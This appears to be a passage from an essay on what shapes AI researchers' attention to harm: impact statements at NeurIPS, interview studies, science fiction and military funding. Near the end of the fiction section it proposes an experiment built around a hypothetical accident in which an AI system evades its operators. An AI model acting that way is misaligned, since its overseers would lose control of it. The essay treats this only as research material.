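For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10 per cent of the papers opted out. The average statement had 169 words, and the shortest had two ("Not applicable"). The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its analysis of misuse, bias and energy use.

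Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 words per statement close in meaning to "positive" and 3.6 close in meaning to "negative". Words for strengths appeared about twice as often as words for limitations. The researchers call this a crude measure, because an author can name a benefit, such as helping hospitals, without using any of the positive words. The real imbalance may therefore be larger than the one they measured.

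Among papers written entirely by company researchers, 7 per cent opted out, compared with 11 per cent of those written entirely by academics. If employers were the main reason for leaving out harms, the company rate should have been higher. However, the company figure represents only eight papers, so the difference may be chance, and a paper can avoid the subject without formally opting out. The field of research made a much larger difference, with a quarter of theory papers opting out but only 2 per cent of those on applications.

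### What the authors wrote

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted their contents into themes. The most common was efficiency, in 90 statements, followed by bias and fairness (72), robustness and reliability (64) and privacy (58). Effects on the environment appeared in 30 statements, effects on jobs in 19, and effects on the media, mostly through fake news and faked images, in 18.

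Machine-learning researchers already try to improve efficiency and robustness, so many authors were restating their technical results under a new heading. Some connected a technical gain to society, for example by pointing out that a faster method uses less energy, but others left readers to work out the benefit. The word "bias" was particularly confusing because it can mean unfair treatment of a group of people or a systematic error in an estimate, and Nanayakkara and colleagues could not always tell which an author meant.

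Their categories of impact don't include loss of control over AI or extinction. Authors asked about the consequences of one paper will consider what that paper makes possible, and a better way of removing noise from photographs doesn't threaten humanity. But if most papers are small steps, nobody has to discuss their combined effect. A rule that requires authors to assess each paper separately could leave out the largest dangers even if every author answers honestly.

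Authors also had standard ways of mentioning a harm without dwelling on it. One group described the benefits of its work and ended by saying that any reinforcement learning method, which trains a system by reward, could have military uses, and that theirs was "no exception". Another wrote that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse existing technology, because it improved on that technology without adding a radically new ability. This claim, which is close to the replaceability argument, may be true of a single paper, but nearly every machine learning paper improves on existing technology.

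Some authors copied the sentence that the conference had offered to theorists, which said that their work presented no foreseeable societal consequence. In 72 of the 300 statements, authors said or implied who should deal with the harms. These were sometimes the authors themselves or other researchers, and sometimes companies, policymakers or the people who would deploy the system. In another 22, authors recommended precautions without saying who should take them.

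### Silence without a censor

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) provides a baseline to compare the statements with, which helps in judging how much the rule changed. The study analysed 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and another leading conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before the new rule. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and recorded every quality it presented as desirable.

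Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention any possible harm, one mentioned a harm in passing, and one discussed harm. The authors valued performance in 96 papers and mentioned justice or autonomy in none. Only 15 papers explained how their work met a need in society, and most of those did so briefly.

A year later, about 80 per cent of the statements at NeurIPS contained at least one word for something negative. This comparison exaggerates the change, because Birhane and colleagues studied only highly cited papers, which had no section on harms, and because some of the negative words in 2020 were probably technical. But sampling alone cannot explain a rise from 2 per cent to about 80, and thousands of researchers could not have discovered in a few months that technology can do harm. Many of them must have been able to name a risk earlier and left it out because the usual form of a paper had no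 place for it.

The rise supports the claim that publication rules influence what researchers say, but the earlier papers weaken the claim about employers. Only 24 per cent of the papers from 2008 and 2009 had an author from a company, compared with 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019. If company control explained why papers left out harms, the older papers should have said noticeably more about harm, but only two papers from all four years mentioned it. University researchers were leaving out harms before companies had much influence on these conferences.

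Birhane and colleagues are more critical of companies. They argue that researchers define values such as efficiency and performance in ways that help those who are already powerful. For example, a method may count as a success because it gets better results from amounts of data that only a few companies can collect. On their account, a company can influence research without forbidding anything, because it pays for the work that other researchers cite and try to beat. This is plausible, but it would be hard to distinguish from researchers and companies happening to like the same things.

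### "That's important, but"

In a study by Do and colleagues, 20 computer scientists from North American research universities, nine of them working mainly in AI or a related area, gave interviews about the unintended consequences of their work. All 20 called it important to consider such consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time thinking about the subject, and four said they spent none.

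These people knew that research can go wrong, since 18 of them described unintended consequences of their own work. One researcher's team released a demonstration of a language system, not expecting many people to try it. Users sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave, and the researcher spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter.

Several interviewees thought their work was too early or too obscure to hurt anyone. Others trusted their good intentions. One said her research was meant to reduce a problem in society, so it made no sense to worry about its negative effects. Some relied on their university's review board, which approves research on human subjects. American rules require these boards to consider the people taking part in a study, not the later effects of its results on society, so the review did not cover the risks these researchers relied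 on it to catch.

The researchers' most common complaint about academia was the pressure to publish quickly. One described a tendency to keep going until the results arrived, without stopping to think about consequences. Another said that junior colleagues, who need publications to keep their jobs, had no time or clarity of mind for such questions. The researchers were free to write about harm, but they would not have been promoted for it. Their employers influenced what they said by rewarding other work rather than by forbidding criticism.

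Grant applications had a similar effect. One interviewee said researchers usually describe the impact of their work positively to get funding. Another had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and said this was more or less why the agency was paying for it.

The interviews don't show that everyone who calls consequences important thinks so, since it is awkward to tell a researcher who studies the subject that you don't care about it. Do and colleagues tried to make honesty easier by asking about habits in the interviewees' laboratories and by explaining that the topic was fairly new to computer science. As many as 14 of the 20 then admitted to giving consequences little or no time, so at least some were willing to say unflattering things about themselves.

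### Wording or thinking?

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on good research practice. The organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One item asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects of their work on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, but authors could also use it to describe another experiment.

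The checklist lasted longer than the statement. Papers submitted to the 2025 conference still had to include it or be rejected without review, and it still asked whether authors had discussed effects on society. Authors could answer "no" or "not applicable" if they gave a reason, and a "no" was not enough on its own to get a paper rejected.

Other conferences borrowed the idea. According to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), the main computer vision conference of 2022 strongly encouraged authors to discuss consequences "in a concrete manner". ICML made an impact statement compulsory in 2024, but it offered authors a ready-made sentence saying that their work had many potential consequences and that none needed special mention. An author who uses that sentence can follow the rule without thinking about consequences.

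The 2020 rule clearly changed what researchers wrote, and there are a few signs that it also changed how they thought. A survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, described by Ashurst and colleagues, found that 16 per cent had sought outside help with their statement, and that some supporters of the rule valued the thought process most. However, the survey had only 50 respondents, and the great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, including just under half who had spent less than one.

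The rule's timing also makes it unlikely to affect research much. NeurIPS announced it when many projects were well advanced, and Nanayakkara and colleagues found that most authors seemed to have written their statements at the end. An author who discovers a serious danger the week before the deadline has already done the work, and a student may need the publication to graduate. One researcher told Do and colleagues that the statements were "a bandage" on the deeper question of whether a project should go ahead, and that reviewers rarely took them seriously.

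None of the 20 interviewees described considering consequences from the start, though at least one or two should have if the rule had changed how researchers plan their work. They described doing so when a grant application, a review board or a conference required it. This suggests that the rule had not created a habit of thinking ahead by the time the interviews were published, three years later. The interviews can't prove this, because fewer than half of the interviewees worked mainly in AI and nobody had interviewed them before 2020.

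Impact statements also don't show the strongest effect, which is that researchers abandon some work before there is a paper to put a statement in. Three of the people interviewed had abandoned a project or an idea after seeing what it might lead to. One was a doctoral student whose adviser turned down an idea at the start because of its possible bad uses.

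## Does fiction draw people into the field and colour what they fear?

Many researchers first met intelligent machines in books and films they enjoyed as children, long before employers or conference organisers could influence them. In *Reading Robots*, DeFalco notes that robot designers often cite *Star Wars*, Isaac Asimov's novels and Pixar films as inspiration for how their machines look and behave, and quotes the roboticist Alan Winfield calling robotics "a science born out of fiction".

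If stories bring people into the field, they may also affect which dangers those people take seriously. There is little evidence on either question. In *AI & SF?*, McCarty (2022) told an online discussion group that he was still looking for comprehensive studies of AI and science fiction. The empirical study he mentioned consisted of twenty interviews.

### What twenty AI researchers read

In those interviews, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard asked AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. Their paper, *What AI researchers read*, identifies six areas of AI in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and models of the future. Dillon's *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (2022) gives examples of each.

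The effects on research focus were modest. A researcher in network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it hadn't given them their ideas. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with human emotion, said that Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of how people behave. In the clearest example of an effect on career choice, Asimov's robot stories were a key reason one researcher went into cognitive robotics. That researcher wanted to become a real Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in those stories.

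Shared reading also helps researchers feel that they belong to a group. A major British AI research centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe a rich and peaceful society run largely by benevolent AI. One interviewee took the names as a signal that she ought to read both authors. Dillon warns that shared tastes can exclude people as well as unite them, particularly if, as the interviews suggest, the stories that matter most in the field are mainly by white Anglo-American men. A student who has never read Banks may miss the jokes and wonder whether she belongs, even though she can do the research well.

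Researchers who speak to the public have to deal with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. They use such stories as examples, or as a starting point for explaining how little the stories resemble real research. Fiction also helped some interviewees think about ethics. One found Andrei Tarkovsky's films better for considering questions about minds than the philosophical literature, and another credited Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* with making them more self-conscious about ethics. Interviewees mentioned the Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy about settling Mars as models of the future, and the life and writing of the Bloomsbury group as a model for a world in which nobody has to work.

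Twenty interviews can show that these things happen but not how often. People who agree to discuss their reading are also likely to say it was useful, especially to a professor of literature. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call the study preliminary and call for further research to test their categories. Dillon is also sceptical of the most popular stories about influence. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, although people often say he invented it in his fiction. His fictional space elevator did inspire Marvin Minsky, who spent six months trying unsuccessfully to design one with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

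### Minsky and his friends

In an interview recorded in 2011, Web of Stories' *Why I prefer science fiction to general literature*, Minsky said that he generally read very little except science fiction and science. Other novels all seemed to him to tell the same story, in which some not very interesting people make a mistake, their lives become complicated, and at the end they get better or get killed. He thought science fiction writers each tried to do something completely different. He became friends with Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke, who lived for a time on the third floor of Minsky's house, and he called these writers and their circle "my community".

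Minsky also credited one story for his interest in the mind. Asimov's "Runaround" appeared in March 1942, when Minsky was 14, and he said that afterwards he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark from an April 1992 *New York Times* article celebrating Asimov. Minsky was therefore looking back fifty years, and he had reason to be generous to a friend. By his own account he had read the classics of the genre before he discovered Asimov, so he already liked strange ideas about science. The story may have turned that interest towards minds, or it may have been the example he remembered best.

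Some researchers also write fiction. Minsky co-wrote a thriller, *The Turing Option*, and John McCarthy wrote a short story called "The Robot and the Baby". Between 2010 and 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long and very popular work of fan fiction. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an attempt to teach talented young people a style of reasoning that could set them on a path to preventing hostile superintelligence. If it worked, fiction brought people into AI safety who were worried about AI before they had done any research on it. This selection effect would be part of the reason the safety community is more worried than other researchers.

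Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who studied robotics laboratories at MIT, complains in *The truth is no stranger than fiction when it comes to robots* that scientists now create the fiction, that they are free to project any fantasy they like onto their machines, and that they stand to make a lot of money from it.

Company founders have favourite novels too. The magazine Nautilus reports that Jeff Bezos cites the Culture series, which depicts a utopia, and Sergey Brin of Google cites *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's novel about hackers and computer viruses in an Orwellian Los Angeles. Brin built an enormous technology company, as Bezos did, so a gloomy story evidently doesn't have to put a reader off technology.

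### Engineers at NASA and researchers on games

Two small studies asked people in related fields about their motives. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, a 2009 conference paper by Fleischmann and Templeton, draws on oral-history interviews with fourteen scientists and engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The two researchers coded the transcripts line by line, first separately and then together, and sorted the influences on people's careers into ten clusters. Science fiction was one, and the others included the space programme, school and university courses, the job market, family and friends, luck, and a fascination with the night sky.

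Some interviewees said science fiction maintained an interest they already had. One said that it "kept me interested in science and astronomy". Fleischmann and Templeton admit that it is highly speculative to ask adults which childhood influences determined their careers, and that fourteen people can't show how likely any influence is. They still conclude that the study provides evidence that science fiction influences career choices, but it is evidence only that some scientists believe it influenced theirs.

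*Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) is a survey of people who do research on AI for games. Cook wrote to 114 researchers with recent conference papers and asked them to pass the survey on to their co-authors. He received only 27 replies, so he tells readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated personal interest at 4.7 on average as a motive for their work, the highest score in the survey. Commercialisation scored lowest, at 1.93, and only 1.5 among those under 30. People may be reluctant to admit that they care about money, but about half had already mentioned personal interest when Cook first asked them to describe their motives in their own words. Some were studying games they had played for decades.

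These replies fit the idea that people enter a field because something in it delighted them early on, though for these researchers that was often the games themselves. The replies also fit the idea of technical sweetness, since someone who loves a problem doesn't need a story about robots to start working on it.

Cook also read every AI paper from one 2021 games conference and found that none mentioned the researchers' personal interest in the subject, so published papers are a poor place to look for the influence of fiction. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from the leading conference on how people interact with computers for six terms connected with science fiction, and found references to it in 83, or about 1.4 per cent. Unlike an interview, the count doesn't depend on anyone's memory.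 But researchers drawn to the field by fiction have little reason to mention it in a technical paper, so the low count is weak evidence of how many people fiction attracted.

### Stories as scenarios and as an excuse

"Runaround" also shows how fiction can help people think about risk. Asimov's robots obey three laws, which in order of priority require them to protect people, obey orders and preserve themselves. In the story, a robot on Mercury is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous place. Its makers have given it an unusually strong drive to protect itself because it was expensive. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where this drive balances the order, while the men who need the selenium are in danger of dying. The robot is neither malicious nor broken, but its designers failed to foresee how two rules that each seemed sensible would interact.

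This story gives readers a version of Stuart Russell's badly specified goal that is easy to remember and discuss with colleagues. But fiction has a weakness as a source of scenarios, because writers choose them for their drama. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that fiction changes how likely different futures seem to researchers as well as to the public. If so, people who have seen many fictional robot uprisings will overrate the chance of one compared with that of a dull failure in a benefits office. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, reports Isabella Hermann's view that stories about conscious machines distract from present harms, as other critics say talk of extinction does.

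The same stories can help researchers avoid discussing the public's fears. Pintér describes work by Jenny Kitzinger (2010), who interviewed scientists and policymakers and examined documents and media coverage. She found that scientists blamed science fiction for public fears about new technologies, and she called this explanation an alibi. Scientists who attribute a worry to films can dismiss it without considering whether it is justified. They also applied a double standard, treating fiction as inspiring for experts but misleading for everyone else.

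AI researchers have often talked about the public in this way. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Tony Zador compared fears about AI to science fiction, though they also gave other reasons. The comparison alone is a bad argument, because a film isn't evidence for or against the disaster it shows. It may still influence researchers, because they fear ridicule.

The alibi also depends on ordinary people taking films literally. Kitzinger and Emmy Hughes had already tested this in Britain, using 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but many did so ironically or critically, as a quick way of expressing a belief they already held. Someone who says "it's like *Frankenstein*" about modified crops may mean that companies are releasing something they can't take back, which is a serious objection.

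Survey results are mixed. Pintér reports that Liang and Lee surveyed a representative sample of 1,541 American adults in 2015 and found that those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, after allowing for demographic differences. The association was moderate, and the reason could be that anxious people enjoy frightening films. In a later American survey, Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether people supported AI. Fans who followed technology news were more supportive, while those who often talked about technology were less supportive.

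Those surveys covered members of the public, but Kumar and Rukmini (2024) studied 128 engineering students, who are closer to the people who build the machines. After watching science fiction films and reading an article about people and robots, nearly half of the students considered a technological takeover realistic. But nobody had recorded their views beforehand, as Pintér points out, so the films may not have changed anyone's mind. None of these studies shows whether AI researchers who grew up on frightening stories worry more than colleagues who grew up on cheerful ones.

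### Astro Boy and the Terminator

Many people explain attitudes to robots in Japan and the West by what each side watched as children. On this account, Japanese roboticists grew up wanting to build a friend, while Western ones grew up expecting robots to be enemies. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, artificial workers rebel and exterminate humanity. In *The Terminator* (1984), machines again try to wipe out humanity. Japanese children had Astro Boy, a kind and heroic robot who first appeared in a comic in 1952.

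The best evidence for the Western half comes from Richardson's fieldwork at MIT. Her book *An Anthropology of Robots and AI* examines how fiction and laboratory practice shape each other, and follows the robot's change from worker in the 1920s to companion in the 2000s. The "annihilation anxiety" in its subtitle refers broadly to the fear that machines will wipe people out or leave nothing distinctive about being human. The anthropology blog CASTAC (2023) quotes her as finding that, because Americans imagined robots as "agents of annihilation", American researchers carefully managed their robots' human qualities and often played them down. The same post adds that designers often make social robots childlike, with large, animated eyes.

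Annihilation anxiety can thus affect how researchers present a machine even if they don't share the fear. A robot with big eyes and a small body looks as if it needs care. Its design, like a verbal description, frames the machine and changes what visitors feel about it. But visitors can't learn from the design what the software can do or who will receive the recordings from the camera behind the eyes.

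Richardson's finding is about researchers responding to the public's imagination, so it is not evidence that *The Terminator* frightened the researchers themselves. Similarly, CASTAC credits *Astro Boy* with making people in Japan more willing to accept robots in their homes, which is a claim about customers rather than roboticists. Neither finding shows that the two groups of roboticists read different things as children, or that this gave them different opinions about danger.

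The dates don't fit very well either, because most people running a Western robotics laboratory in 2000 would have been adults, or nearly so, when *The Terminator* came out. The stories that Western researchers say inspired them also mostly have friendly robots, as in *Star Wars*, *WALL-E* and the work of Asimov, who invented his robots partly because he was tired of mechanical monsters. A Western child who loved R2-D2 had much the same experience as a Japanese child who loved Astro Boy.

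The one systematic comparison between countries involves China rather than Japan. Curran and colleagues (2020), whose work Pintér summarises, compared how American and Chinese newspapers covered AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol. The Chinese newspapers were less likely to present the program as a threat. The researchers attributed this partly to Chinese science fiction, which has no tradition of stories about AI destroying the world. However, the two countries also differ in who controls the press and in how their governments talk about technology, and the study examined newspaper coverage rather than roboticists' views. The contrast between Japan and the West may still be real, but the evidence for it is largely anecdotal.

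### Remembering a cause

The largest surveys of scientists' taste in fiction come from astronomy. For *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations in the UK astronomy community*, Stanway (2022) put up a poster at a national meeting and invited people to place a sticker on a chart to show how much they liked or disliked science fiction and how much it had influenced their career or life choices. Of the 239 participants, 93 per cent liked the genre and 69 per cent said it had influenced them.

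Two years later Boissier (2024), in *On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers and Science Fiction*, put similar questions to French astronomers in an online form and received 110 replies. Almost as many liked science fiction (88 per cent), but only 46 per cent reported any influence. Boissier suggests that the French don't regard science fiction as serious literature and are therefore less willing to admit that it affected them. It may also have affected fewer of them, and the different methods may explain some of the gap. But if Boissier is right, researchers' answers depend partly on whether their profession considers it respectable to report being influenced by science fiction.

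People also tend to tell their lives as stories in which early events lead to later ones. A roboticist who read Asimov at twelve remembers it because she became a roboticist. Her brother, who read the same book and became a dentist, has forgotten it. Even if she answers honestly, a survey of roboticists will include her and not her brother, so it can overstate the book's influence on career choice.

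A small calculation shows why the brother matters. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 mathematically able teenagers love science fiction, and one in ten of both the fans and the other 300 goes into AI. The field gains 70 fans and 30 others. In a survey, 70 per cent of these researchers would say they love science fiction, and many would sincerely name the book that started it all, although fiction had drawn nobody into the field. Detecting a real effect would require knowing how many of the teenagers who did something else also loved science fiction. None of the studies of AI researchers, NASA staff or astronomers has that comparison group. Stanway observes that science fiction films take 10 to 20 per cent of the box office, but a market share doesn't show what proportion of people like the genre.

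Orthia (2019), whose results Stanway reports, surveyed 575 people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*, only 35 per cent of whom worked in a science-related job. Between 75 and 78 per cent said that their interest in the programme had made no difference to their education or career. Far more of the astronomers, 69 per cent, reported an influence, but a single television series is much narrower than a whole genre.

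Even if researchers read more science fiction than other people, that would not prove that the books drew them into the field. A child who is curious about space may read astronomy books and science fiction for the same reason. Several members of the astronomy group at the University of Warwick told Stanway that their interest in science had come first. Fiction could also affect who stays. If people who dislike science fiction jokes and references leave a laboratory, those who remain will be mostly fans, even if fiction had no effect on who joined.

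### A study that would settle it

A convincing study would begin before anyone had chosen a career. Researchers could recruit 20,000 twelve-year-olds in Japan, the United States and Britain, and record what they read and watch, their marks in mathematics, their interest in science and their parents' jobs. They would then randomly assign each school a book club that reads either stories about robots and AI or historical adventures. Random assignment matters because curious children would otherwise choose the robot stories.

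The researchers would have to wait until the children were about thirty. Suppose each club had 10,000 children, and 100 from the history club and 150 from the robot club had gone into AI or robotics. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 16, so a gap of 50 would be hard to dismiss, but a gap of 10 would not be evidence of an effect. The real study would need to be larger, because children at the same school resemble one another. A year in a book club is also much less exposure than a childhood spent reading Asimov, so the researchers should separately compare devoted readers of robot stories with children who had the same marks and interests but read other things.

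The effect on fear would be quicker to test because the subjects could be people already in the field. Several hundred AI researchers in the three countries would read the same description of an accident in which a system evades its operators. For a randomly chosen half, the description would add that the accident resembles the plot of a famous film. Everyone would then say anonymously how likely and how serious such an accident was, and whether they would raise it at a conference under their own name. If mentioning the film lowered the estimates, it would be distorting researchers' judgement of the danger. If the estimates stayed the same but fewer people were willing to raise the subject, the mention would have affected only what they would say in public.

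## Does military money attract researchers, repel them or change their work?

Science fiction has also influenced the people who commission robots. For his book *Wired for War* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, interviewed hundreds of robot scientists, soldiers, novelists, politicians and human rights workers. Singer (2009) said in *Military 2.0* that he was surprised by how openly people credited science fiction with influencing both what scientists built and what the armed forces asked for. A Marine colonel would tell him about watching a *Star Wars* film with his children and thinking it would be cool to have something like that. An idea from a film can therefore reach a laboratory through a contract, and the engineer who works on it may not have seen the film.

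Fiction also inspired some people to refuse military work, so a taste for science fiction evidently doesn't determine whether someone will take the Pentagon's money. Leo Szilard credited H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which features atomic bombs, with giving him the idea of the nuclear chain reaction. At the end of the novel, scientists try to organise against war. Singer says in Harper's *Prepare for the Robot Wars* that the book now inspires refuseniks who want to keep robotics from going the way of atomic research.

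### People who refuse

Singer met one refusenik, Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to TechRadar's *When are the metal ones coming for me?*, Nourbakhsh turns down Pentagon funding, despite the huge sums on offer, and builds the robots he thinks will contribute most to society. Singer says the refuseniks think of the physicists who built the atomic bomb and regretted it for the rest of their lives. They want roboticists to argue about ethics now to avoid the same regret.

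Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who later warned about machines with badly specified goals, refused a similar request in 1947. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts that he developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener (1947) published his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels*. Scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but he thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that this could have the gravest consequences. In his view, the scientists who worked on the bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he did not expect to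 publish anything more that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

Wiener called his refusal a "pro forma" protest because he knew the company could get the paper from the government. He was glad the paper was hard to find because this gave him an opportunity to raise the moral issue, and he published the letter so that other scientists could decide for themselves. According to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, Wiener cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines in the same month because the military had funded the symposium. The replaceability argument has little force against this kind of refusal, since Wiener was trying to influence his colleagues and did not expect to stop the missile.

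Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher who spent most of his career at the universities of Texas and Michigan, gives a similar reason for turning down even harmless military projects. In a passage quoted by Trinity News, he accepts that military agencies fund some virtuous research. But he regards his refusal as "a testimony" that must be clear and visible to be useful, and he thinks taking money for benign projects would make it less clear.

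Kuipers had objected to war long before he became a professor. *A Focus on Trust*, Mackenzie's profile of him for Swarthmore College's magazine, describes how Kuipers applied to be a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and decided to go to jail if the draft board turned him down. He joined the Quakers in 1975, while he was a graduate student at MIT. There he studied how a robot could use its sensors to map its surroundings, and DARPA paid for another year of research after his doctorate. He then realised that the only likely sponsors for the next stage wanted the technology for cruise missiles, and he resolved never to accept military funding again.

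Kuipers's refusal of military money is mostly a selection effect, because he already objected to war and the prospect of military work drove him away. He still accepted DARPA's money for a year and stopped only when he saw what the next sponsors wanted. Wiener, by contrast, had worked on one weapon and changed his mind about helping with others after seeing how his government used the atomic bomb.

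Both men continued to do well after refusing military money. Wiener was already famous, and Kuipers found other projects and supervised 37 doctoral students. A young researcher who turned down the only available grant and had to leave the field would be much harder for an interviewer to find. The known cases may therefore make refusing look easier than it is.

### Why researchers avoid the subject

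Singer's 2010 essay *The Ethics of Killer Apps* lists seven obstacles to discussing the morality of new military technology. Some mainly concern the public or the laws of war, but others help explain why researchers say so little.

Engineers and ethicists work separately. A robotics professor told Singer that discussing ethics would require him to put on a philosopher's hat, "which I don't have". Singer also cites a 2009 survey of 25 people whom the trade association for unmanned vehicles had identified as the top stakeholders in robotics. The survey asked whether they foresaw any social, ethical or moral problems from the continued development of unmanned systems, and 60 per cent answered "No", which Singer calls an "ostrich attitude".

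The 60 per cent who answered "No" were only 15 people, and a trade association's top stakeholders probably include people who sell the machines. Still, "No" was a remarkable answer to such a broad question when American drones were already killing people in Pakistan, where rock songs accused the United States of fighting without honour. A bare "No" doesn't show whether people were downplaying problems they knew about or had never considered the question. Some of the 15 may have done the former and others the latter, as the professor's remark about the hat suggests.

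Some researchers also discouraged others from raising the subject. After Singer gave a talk at a leading engineering school, a professor sent him an angry email reproaching him for "troubling" the students by asking them to think about the ethics of their work. One email doesn't establish that the community shared this norm, but the professor was trying to enforce it. Students also had few places to look for guidance. A young doctor can consult a code of ethics, but Singer wrote that a robotics student had none to help with questions such as whose money to accept. He contrasted robotics with the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5 per cent of its annual budget for discussing the ethical, legal and social implications of its work.

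Another obstacle is the hope that better technology will solve the moral problem. Ron Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, was working on an "ethical governor", software intended to make armed robots behave more ethically in war than soldiers do. Singer objected that it existed only as a design, and he doubted that a working version would solve the problem, because the laws of war are often unclear and some fighters deliberately exploit them. A programmer would struggle to write a rule for a case in Somalia where a gunman fired at an American soldier from behind two kneeling women, with four children sitting on his back. But Arkin's hope can attract conscientious people to military work, since someone who expects robots to save lives may feel a duty to build them.

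Technical thinking can also lead researchers to talk about deaths as if they were defects. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Wired for War* (2009), Singer recalled a scientist working on robots for the Pentagon who told him there were no real ethical or legal problems unless the machine killed the wrong people repeatedly, and then "it's just a product recall issue". He may have been joking. Military funding did not keep another researcher from discussing the subject. He told Singer that many people want to think the technology is too far off to need discussing, and that anyone who thinks so is "brain dead".

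Singer found people most evasive about armed robots that act on their own. He told Harper's that specialists and officers changed the subject or insisted that people would always want a human in control. Yet he had come across many programmes aimed at removing human control, including four Pentagon research projects on armed autonomous systems.

The armed forces sometimes invite critics to discuss the ethics of military robots. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose parents had taken him on marches against the Vietnam War, spoke on the subject to an audience that was about half uniformed officers. Goertzel (2009) reports in *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots* that one speaker wanted an international ban on machines that make lethal decisions, while another thought such machines were sometimes acceptable. Goertzel considered a ban unenforceable because countries wouldn't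 let their adversaries inspect their robots' software. He left thinking the military took the subject very seriously, but he still didn't have "a great gut feeling" about superintelligent robots built for battle.

DARPA has since offered to pay for research on ethics. Its 2024 budget request included $5 million for ASIMOV, a programme on how well autonomous weapons can follow ethical standards, with $22 million to follow in 2025. The New Republic reports that this meant paying philosophers far more than they usually earn. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on military robots, told the magazine that there were plenty of unemployed philosophers, but questioned how many wanted to work for the military. If only those willing to do so apply, DARPA will hear much more about how autonomous weapons should behave than about whether to build them.

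### One renewal at a time

Singer thinks perhaps nothing matters more than money in deciding what researchers work on and who gets to talk about it. He quotes Kuipers on what happened to several of his colleagues.

Kuipers describes how military funding can gradually change researchers and their work. A researcher begins with a completely fine project funded by DARPA or another military agency. By the time the grant is due for renewal, students depend on it for support. The programme officer can continue to fund the same work, but the proposal now has to use a military example. The researcher agrees, since only the language has changed. At the next renewal, money for pure research is running low, but the agency can still support the laboratory if it works on some applications the military really needs. At the renewal after that, the researcher has to visit commanders regularly and convince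 them that the invention will help in the field. After a decade or two, Kuipers says, the researcher has become a different person, who looks back on their younger self and thinks, "How naïve".

Suppose a professor seeks funding for a robot that finds its way around an unfamiliar building. In the first proposal, the building is a hospital. In the second, it is an enemy headquarters, although the program is identical. The third adds software that recognises people carrying guns, and by the fourth the professor is demonstrating the robot at an army base. The professor might have refused if the funding agency had asked for the final version at the start. At each renewal, though, the professor has to choose between making a small concession and telling several students that they have no funding.

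On this account, military money changes the work first and the researcher's opinions afterwards. Motivated reasoning could explain the change of opinion, because spending years on work you think is wrong is uncomfortable, and it is easier to conclude that your earlier objections were naive. The colleagues might instead say that someone who has talked to soldiers for years may have learned how robots protect them from roadside bombs, and may have given up an objection that was based on ignorance.

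Kuipers had rejected military money, so he was inclined to see his colleagues' path as a slippery slope. He doesn't name them or say how many there were. Selection could also explain part of what he saw. Suppose ten researchers start with military grants, and the two who mind most leave at each of three renewals. A colleague who meets only the remaining four may think the money changed them, even if some of them never objected to it.

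Universities as well as individual laboratories depend on this money. In May 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would significantly cut the rate at which it reimbursed recipients of its research funding. Jewish Currents' *Higher Ed's Bad Bargain* (2025) reports that three university associations and twelve institutions sued the following month.

### The shelter of "basic research"

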